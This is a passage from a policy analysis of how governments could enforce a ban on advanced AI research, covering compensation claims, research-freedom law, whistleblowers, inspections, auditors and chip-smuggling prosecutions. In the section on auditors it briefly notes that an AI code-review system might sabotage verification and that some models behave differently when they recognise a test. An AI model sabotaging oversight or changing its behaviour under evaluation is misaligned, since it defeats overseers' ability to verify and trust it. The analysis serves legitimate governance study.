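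The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industrial supplies for national defence, is the most likely substitute for a new law. President Biden cited it in 2023 when he ordered companies to report their largest training runs. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Mark and Scher think the Act might let a president require cloud providers to prioritize approved customers, and perhaps let him classify advanced chips as scarce materials. But Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, and Mark and Scher consider it too risky a basis for restricting AI. The president's emergency economic powers have a similar weakness because they concern foreign threats and foreign property.

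The major questions doctrine would not stop Congress from passing a ban itself, but Congress would have to state plainly what the new department may forbid. Congress would also have to let the department act quickly. Under the ordinary procedure for important regulations, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposal, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. These steps could take seven or eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure.

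### Claims for compensation

Companies that obeyed a ban might demand compensation for their losses. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, so it would have to pay for a lawful data centre that it seized to run its own models. It usually doesn't have to pay when it only forbids a harmful use. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when Kansas banned alcohol.

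In an even closer case, the government ordered most gold mines to close in 1942, hoping the miners would move to more useful wartime work. The owners sued for compensation and lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), although they had done nothing harmful.

Courts now look mainly at how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took. A company with a large cluster of chips would probably lose, because it could still rent them out for lawful work. Investors who bought chips after Congress began debating a ban would have an even weaker claim. A company that had to delete a finished model would have a better argument, because it would lose the model's entire value. But the Supreme Court has warned owners of commercial goods that new regulations may make them worthless. If the company forfeited the model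 after a conviction, it would normally receive no compensation.

Congress can compensate researchers even if the Constitution does not require it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a private inventor to keep a patent application secret, and the inventor can claim compensation for the resulting damage. A similar payment might persuade AI researchers to report a restricted discovery instead of hiding it.

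Germany had to compensate energy companies for part of its nuclear phase-out. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament shortened the operating lives of the country's nuclear power stations. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out in 2016 but found that some owners were entitled to compensation for lost production rights and wasted investment. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. A European country that encouraged AI data centres and then banned their main use could face similar claims.

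### Freedom of research in Europe

Several European legal texts explicitly protect scientific research, which the US Constitution does not mention. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and requires respect for academic freedom. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice relied partly on Article 13 when it ruled against Hungary's new conditions for foreign universities, which had led the Central European University to move most of its teaching to Vienna.

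The EU could restrict AI research if it did so by law, left the core of scientific freedom intact and went no further than necessary. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights itself prohibits one kind of scientific project, the reproductive cloning of human beings.

Under Article 5(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, science, research and teaching are free. The Constitutional Court interprets this as covering any serious and systematic attempt to find the truth. The article does not give parliament a general power to restrict research, so a restriction must protect something else of constitutional value, such as human life or dignity.

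German law nevertheless makes some research punishable by prison. Under the Embryo Protection Act of 1990, anyone who uses a human embryo for a purpose other than preserving it can be sentenced to up to three years in prison. Cloning an embryo or altering the genes that a person will pass on can lead to five. Supporters justify the Act by appealing to the embryo's dignity and right to life. The Act has remained in force for more than 35 years, although parliament agreed in 2002 to let researchers import some existing embryonic stem cells with official permission.

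The embryo law shows that scientists can be imprisoned for their research even though the constitution protects science. An AI ban would be harder to justify, because embryo research certainly destroys embryos, whereas AI research might never kill anyone. The government could draw support from a 2010 decision in which the Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including some that affected research, partly because scientists had not settled the long-term effects. But those rules did not ban the research. A German court would ask whether licensing or monitoring could protect people just as well, and a limit on very large training runs would pass that test more easily than MIRI's list of restricted fields.

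### The UN covenant

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". It also recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, which opponents of a ban could cite on behalf of patients waiting for new medicines. Supporters of a ban could also cite the covenant. It permits legal limits that promote the general welfare in a democratic society, and in 2020 the UN committee that monitors it endorsed precautions against unacceptable harm when the science is uncertain.

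The UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights can criticise a country but cannot strike down its laws. China ratified the covenant in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, so an American researcher could not use it to challenge a ban in court.

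## Detecting prohibited research

Prosecutors can charge people under a ban only if investigators find the research. Scher lists 28 measures governments could use to enforce the MIRI draft's research rules, with three kinds of violator in mind. A state might run a secret project with hidden data centres and professional security. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might do banned work inside an otherwise lawful business. Academics and others with modest resources might continue banned work because they believe in it.

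Inspectors know where to find a company, so their main difficulty is telling its forbidden experiments from its permitted ones. With a secret state project or a small group, they first have to learn that it exists. Scher groups the measures by purpose:

| Purpose | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants |
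| Monitoring declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors |
| Checking what declared chips are doing | 5 | Review of training code and data |
| Keeping dangerous tools from spreading | 3 | Better security for algorithms and models |

### How much computing power a hidden project needs

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also works at MIRI, tried to measure how many chips researchers need to improve AI methods. He listed 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, he added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under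 various limits.

Scher's figure is that eight H100 chips would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations studied. A limit on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would also have allowed about half of them. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to develop, on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in under three hours. Other innovations need few operations but many chips. Researchers developed ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, on hardware with about the capacity of 50 H100s.

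Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed the failed attempts that came before them. He also left out the secret methods of closed companies and everything developers do to a model after pre-training. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold each year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide than eight. But researchers who were short of chips would presumably learn to use them more carefully.

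A researcher also has to find out whether an idea works in a large model. Scher cites two senior Google engineers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, on how often ideas that succeed in small experiments disappoint at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) express the benefit of a new method as a function *f*(*C*). If the old method needs *C* operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*). For some methods, *f* changes with *C*. If *f* is 1.1 in a small experiment and 5 in a frontier training run, a group with eight chips would save about 9% of its operations and might drop an idea that would save a large developer 80%.

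Small hidden groups could therefore keep producing ideas, but they would struggle to tell which ones matter. This makes them less dangerous, unless they pass their ideas to a state that can test them.

### How many people the authorities would have to watch

Scher and colleagues added up the people credited with six leading models and got 2,708. They raised their estimate to about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, because Anthropic, xAI and others publish no comparable lists. They think a few hundred of these people are critical. Looser definitions would include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, the million or so who work for the main chip companies, or the millions or tens of millions who know the basics of AI.

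A government could easily keep in touch with 5,000 people. In 2019 about four million people were eligible for access to US government secrets, and the government checked their backgrounds and finances. But those people accepted the checks in exchange for a job, and researchers under a ban would not have that choice.

The MIRI draft would let officials interview researchers and monitor their employment. The version of Article IX on the If Anyone Builds It website would also let them monitor researchers' "whereabouts", which would be far more intrusive. The draft's precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, was milder. From 1994, it paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they had less reason to sell their skills. Paying AI researchers in the same way would also let the government know where they work, and it would probably cause less resentment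 than tracking their movements.

Scher suggests lie detectors as an extra layer of screening, although he acknowledges that scientists have not found them reliable. In 2003 the US National Research Council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. A polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also fail almost 1,600 innocent people. Any method of screening thousands of mostly law-abiding researchers has this weakness, so a failed test should lead only to further investigation.

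### Whistleblowers

Someone inside a secret project can report things that satellite images and bank records don't show, such as what a training run is for. Scher lists whistleblowers first among the measures against secret projects. He models the rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. If an AI company paid a $100 million fine, an employee who reported the company could receive $10 million to $30 million. But a university group could not pay a large fine, and a foreign government would refuse to, so public funds would have to cover the reward.

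The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers no rewards, because governments might regard them as payment for betraying one's country. It instead requires members to prevent retaliation against whistleblowers, treat confidentiality agreements that would silence them as void, and offer them and their families asylum. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a state could punish its employees and block or alter their messages. They consider it safer for employees to visit a building that the other side secures. Requiring all employees to go would hide which of them had something to report, but it would be impractical for companies such as TSMC, which has around 100,000 staff.

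*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. The rating seems right for a hotline in California but too optimistic for one serving a military laboratory in an authoritarian state.

American law protects AI employees poorly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Most state laws protect only people who report illegal acts, but the risks that worry AI researchers often come from legal conduct. California's SB 53 protects safety warnings, but only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

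Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one has broken the law. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A ban would help whistleblowers even without his bill, because anyone who reported forbidden research would be reporting a crime. Sanders and Casar do not mention whistleblowers in their summary, though protections would be easy to add.

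Large projects are more exposed to whistleblowers than small ones. If *n* people know about a project and each has an independent chance *p* of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person has a 1% chance of exposing a project in a given year, a project with ten people has about a 10% chance of exposure that year, and one with 200 people has an 87% chance. These figures are probably too high for a state project, which can choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little.

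### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union showed how long a government can hide prohibited research. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

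The Soviet government helped draft the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the site but had no right to inspect it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

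In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet programme. If each of 30,000 people had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, the formula would give a 95% chance of exposure in the first year, but it took more than 14 years for a senior insider to defect. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, and many did not know what their colleagues were doing. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred people, so a government with similar control over its scientists could probably hide one for years.

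Inspectors might not have exposed the Soviet programme quickly either. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied any weapons work and restricted what the visitors could see, but the visitors left more suspicious. During the 1980s Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited only the sites Iraq had declared. As a result, the agency adopted a new protocol in 1997. In countries that accept it, inspectors can look for undeclared material.

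### Inspections abroad

The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The host must let them in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Each country has to accept up to 20 inspections a year.

The model for international inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member has ever used this right. Governments may fear that they will be embarrassed if an inspection finds nothing, or that the other country will demand one in return.

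The MIRI draft also makes inspections easier to block than they are under its model, the chemical weapons convention. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against it. The draft instead requires the consensus of its Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each of them run its own intelligence operations against the other. Blocking an inspection would also raise suspicion. When North Korea refused an inspection in 1993 that the atomic energy agency had requested on the basis of intelligence, other governments took the refusal as a sign of guilt.

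AI inspectors would have less physical evidence to look for than weapons inspectors do. A chemical plant can leave traces in soil for years, but a training run may leave only files. Chips still have to be housed somewhere, so inspections should detect a large undeclared data centre more easily than a small research team.

### Search warrants at home

In the United States, police can usually search a laboratory only if a judge issues a warrant. The Fourth Amendment requires that a warrant be based on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and that it describe the place police will search and the things they will seize. Researchers keep notes and logs of their experiments, so a search could produce strong evidence. But a judge should not approve a search merely because someone has AI skills and a few expensive chips.

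Congress could make inspections a condition of an AI licence. The Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it noted that it had recognised only four such industries, including mining and firearms sales, and refused to add hotels. The case for adding frontier AI is stronger because it is more dangerous, but Congress would be wise to let companies ask a judge to review an inspection demand before they comply. Police would need a warrant to search an unlicensed group's premises, because the licence conditions would not apply to it.

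Police might also ask a cloud provider for a list of everyone who rented more than a certain number of chips. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that an order making Google hand over location data for phones near a crime scene was a search under the Fourth Amendment (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A list of chip rentals reveals much less about someone's private life than their movements do, so courts may treat it more like bank records, which investigators can usually obtain without a warrant. Investigators would probably need a warrant to read a customer's code.

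### Intelligence and financial records

Intelligence agencies can help inspectors and police work out where to look by intercepting communications, recruiting informants and studying satellite images. Cold War arms treaties allowed each side to monitor the other in this way and forbade interference. AI research is harder to see than missile silos, however. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

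Scher also wants investigators to search financial records for chip rentals and hiring. If a furniture company started paying for a million chip-hours and a dozen machine-learning specialists, the records would justify questioning the company, though they would not prove a crime. This kind of evidence is most useful against private groups, because a state can pay for a secret project out of its military budget.

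Some researchers may reveal themselves by publishing. The International Atomic Energy Agency already studies scientific journals for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI agency could do the same. A sudden halt in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Under a worldwide ban, researchers who complied would also stop publishing restricted work, so a halt would be a much weaker clue.

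Intelligence can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because their agencies wrongly believed it still had chemical and biological weapons. The MIRI draft permits military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort, so a similar mistake could start another war. American agencies may also lose a source of information. The law that let them collect foreigners' communications from American companies lapsed in June 2026, and Lau and colleagues expected collection to continue only under existing approvals, which run until March 2027.

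### Auditors and automated review inside companies

Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside the companies most likely to do banned research. They could attend meetings, read research plans and ask staff what they are working on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. By comparison, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require the largest AI developers to undergo only two outside audits a year. The auditors would need a federal licence, according to a summary from Trahan's office.

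Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The operator later admitted that its employees had given the commission false information, and paid $28 million. Someone auditing AI research would have an even harder job, because a banned experiment can look the same on a screen as a permitted one.

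Under the MIRI draft, the auditors would come from the United States and China. An auditor employed by the Chinese government would therefore work inside an American company and see some of its most valuable secrets, and American auditors would do the same in China. Neither government is likely to accept this readily.

Automated review could reduce how much of a company's work outsiders see. An AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only suspected violations, such as a new training algorithm. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. The auditors would have to check that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the system. Scher adds that the system itself might sabotage the process. It would also produce false alarms, so a person would have to check its findings before anyone lost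 a job or faced charges.

Scher also proposes a cheaper measure, in which at least five employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that their company was doing no banned research. A dishonest chief executive would have to deceive all of them or persuade them to lie, and any of them could go to a whistleblower hotline instead. But Scher thinks these statements would not stop a highly competent adversary.

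### Reviewing training on monitored chips

A small team might discover a better training method on chips that nobody monitors, but it would still need a large cluster to build a frontier model with that method. The MIRI draft would place nearly all large clusters under monitoring, so Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs there and reject any run that uses an unfamiliar method. The team could then do little with its discovery, even if investigators never found the team.

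Reviewing the code for large computations seems the most promising of the measures that depend on monitoring chips, because it does not require the state to find every small experiment. It has no close precedent, since regulators routinely inspect factories and banks, but none reads the code for every large computation in an industry. The review would also not detect training in a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem for verification.

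Inspectors could also test AI models for unexplained improvements. If a ban holds both computing power and methods constant, new models should not become much better, so a sudden jump would suggest that someone had broken the rules. However, researchers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Inspectors also could not test a model they did not know about. Many of these measures would become less reliable if AI systems took over most of the research, because there would be fewer human researchers who could be interviewed about their employers or offered asylum.

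### Surveillance and political misuse

A government that monitors scientists to stop superintelligence can use the same powers against its critics. At the 1954 hearing on J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, officials used his earlier opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb against him. The FBI had tapped his phone and passed on information about his conversations with his lawyers. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance, and the government did not formally cancel that decision until 2022, 55 years after his death.

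Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, warns that politics could influence the agency that would decide, under the Sanders–Casar bill, which advanced systems may proceed. The risk exists whichever party holds power. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, then lifted the controls by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. An agency with informants and auditors inside every AI company would give a president far more ways to apply pressure.

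Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some of his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programmes much less risky than the more intrusive measures. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would help authoritarians more than their treaty would, because it might give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument is strong for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming will see little to justify new surveillance.

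Congress could reduce the danger by limiting the agency to large training runs and listed research, requiring a judge's approval before it searches private files, and making it delete information about people it has cleared. Congress could also bar officials from using what they find in unrelated prosecutions, such as the charges over drug-company payments that followed the search for Thomas Butler's missing plague samples. But such limits work only where independent courts enforce them. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, and the MIRI draft could not work without China.

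## What enforcement of AI chip export controls shows

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022 and now prosecutes people who smuggle them. These controls are the closest existing test of whether criminal law can keep an input to AI research away from people who want it. Chips are probably easier to control than people or ideas.

### Which exports need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, introduced the controls in October 2022. An exporter needs a licence to send China a chip that exceeds certain limits. The main limit is on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. This limit has been 4,800 since October 2023. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second,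 so its TPP is about 15,800.

The first version of the rule covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as basically identical to the restricted A100 and H100, apart from slower connections and, in the H800, weaker performance on some high-precision calculations. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. BIS restricted both chips in October 2023, so Nvidia designed the weaker H20. In April 2025, BIS began requiring a licence for that too. If a research ban sets a limit on training runs, developers will probably design their runs to fall just below it.

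The rules also apply to resales, so a Malaysian company needs an American licence to resell an H100 to China. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill, and a fine of up to $1 million. But until November 2026, American companies could generally ship advanced chips to customers in Malaysia and Singapore without a licence. Many of the smuggling cases involve shipments through these two countries.

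### Dummy servers and false labels

In March 2026, prosecutors announced the largest case, against a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the company posed as the final user while a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. They say at least $510 million of servers went there within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

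When the manufacturer audited the buyer that August, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of nonworking replicas, some of which they reused for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and another man preparing the replicas, and prosecutors say the two used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

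In an earlier case, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million in transfers from China. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors charged two other men in the investigation. One, Fanyue Gong, allegedly had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts.

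In October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer. He is charged with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The evidence includes bank records and emails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). One packing list showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice then emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

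Prosecutors have also brought several smaller cases:

- In August 2025 they charged two Chinese nationals over tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips that the Californian company ALX Solutions allegedly sent through Singapore and Malaysia, as investingLive (2025) reported.
- In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, writes that the group allegedly used a front company named Janford Realtor.
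- In March 2026 they charged three people with trying to buy chips for China through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

Sentences can be far below the maximum. In June 2026, a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Nagin's research suggests that a short sentence can still deter smugglers if they expect to be caught, but they may not expect that to happen soon. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators in the ALX and Earthmade cases reconstructed the shipments from business records months or years later. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before they announced charges. A large training run takes only a few months, so investigators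 working at that speed would arrive after the developer had finished the model.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI, averaged the results of two methods. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, discounted allegations that might be false, and scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. For the second, it estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of black-market vendors by the number of chips each one might sell in a year.

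The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggled chips that investigators and journalists find. Suppose they know of 150,000 chips that really reached China. If they found 25% of the total, smugglers moved 600,000 chips. The total would be 1.5 million if they found 10%, and under 200,000 if they found 80%. Epoch considers any detection rate from 10% to 80% plausible and uses 25% as its central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

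Two alleged schemes also account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of suspected diversions. One is the Super Micro case. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch accepts that possibly none of the missing chips went to China.

Other evidence supports the view that smuggling is substantial. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, though it thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025,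 while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by this much.

Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power by Epoch's central estimate. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the country's total at 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips would make up about a quarter of that broader total.

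### A small agency with a large job

BIS had roughly 500 to 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025, which Congress raised to about $235 million for fiscal 2026. The Super Micro scheme alone allegedly involved more than ten times the bureau's annual budget. BIS also has to enforce controls on many other goods, including machine tools and aircraft parts. As recently as 2023, a single BIS officer was responsible for checks across Southeast Asia. The FBI and customs investigators also work on smuggling cases, but they have many other crimes to investigate.

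More staff would help, but BIS also has few ways to learn where a chip goes after a sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls depend on checking who uses a chip and detecting resale through other countries. The controls provide no means of doing either. BIS relies on inspections, tips and the seller's own checks, which the replica servers were meant to defeat.

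Officials can be slow to act even when they suspect a company. American authorities investigated Megaspeed for more than two years before putting it on a trade blacklist in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. The delay is a bad sign for a research ban, which would also need quick administrative orders.

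### Changes in the rules

The government changed its policy several times while prosecutors were bringing these cases. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce a worldwide licence requirement President Biden had adopted in January. In July it reversed the restrictions it had placed on the H20 three months earlier. Epoch cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during those three months. Tighter rules can thus increase smuggling, because buyers who lose a legal supplier look for an illegal one.

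In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. The Justice Department revealed its case against Hsu, who had smuggled H200s, on the same day, as The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) recounts. Exporters still needed a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security would no longer refuse applications by default. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets it consider them case by case if an independent American laboratory tests the chips and shipments to China stay below half of the number sold for use in the United States.

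By the end of May 2026, the government had approved exports of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Head Topics. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers moved about 466,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 combined. The figures cover different mixes of chips, and some approved chips may never have shipped. Even so, the government appears to have permitted more chips in six months than smugglers moved in two years. A research ban could lose much of its effect in the same way if a future administration issued permits generously, even with effective investigators.

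Chinese companies could also legally rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). New rules that November required licences for chips going to data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rules also required licences for most exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the second requirement if they file monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

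### Why ideas would leak more easily

A government enforcing chip controls can watch production at a small number of sites, an advantage that controls on research methods would lack. Only a few companies make AI chips, and Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that the fast memory in those chips also comes from a handful of suppliers. Barnett thinks chips already sold would be much harder to track, especially smuggled ones, which may leave no formal records.

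Nvidia's Jensen Huang once dismissed fears of smuggling by saying that its Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tonnes and wouldn't fit in a pocket. A researcher can email a training method, so most of the evidence that exposed the chip smugglers would not exist. The researcher would still have the original, so an auditor would find nothing missing and nobody would need replicas to hide a loss. There would also be no falsified customs forms or payments to freight companies.

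Critics of a research ban can reasonably conclude that a state that loses track of tens of thousands of servers will not keep a short algorithm secret. Supporters would then have to rely on keeping violators from getting the large clusters needed to use the algorithm, but chip smuggling weakens that control too.

### What leaky controls can still achieve

The controls probably leave Chinese developers with far fewer chips than they would otherwise have. Epoch estimates that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggled servers can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets a third to a half fewer.

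Export controls explain only part of the gap. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably buy fewer chips even in a free market. The Chinese government has also restricted imports of the H20. But Epoch attributes some of Huawei's weakness to American controls, and buyers would not pay smugglers such high prices if they could easily get the chips elsewhere.

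The lower a research ban sets its computing limit, the fewer undetected chips it takes to break it. The 27 servers in the Earthmade order would contain 216 H100s if each held the usual eight. At half their peak 16-bit speed, those chips could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half months, but they would need nearly three years to reach the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵. A single undetected purchase of that size could therefore be enough to exceed the MIRI limit, but would be of little use for exceeding the Sanders–Casar threshold quickly. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a control that kept violators to a few hundred would still prevent them from matching today's largest projects.

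Export controls on chips are also harder to enforce, in one respect, than a domestic ban would be. Epoch notes that selling these chips is legal inside China, so vendors can advertise them online and buyers have no reason to hide from the local police. Under a domestic ban, the police could arrest both the people using the chips and their suppliers.

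## Enforcing a ban across borders

Police in a country with a ban can arrest researchers and chip dealers at home, but they have no authority in a country where the same work is legal. Their government can still pass laws about what people do abroad and ask other countries to send suspects back for trial. How well this works depends mostly on how many other countries adopt the ban.

### Charging people for work done abroad

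International law lets a state regulate conduct that has a recognised connection to it. The most common connection is territory. If a company trains a banned model on computers in Texas, the United States can charge everyone responsible, including a manager who gave the order from Paris.

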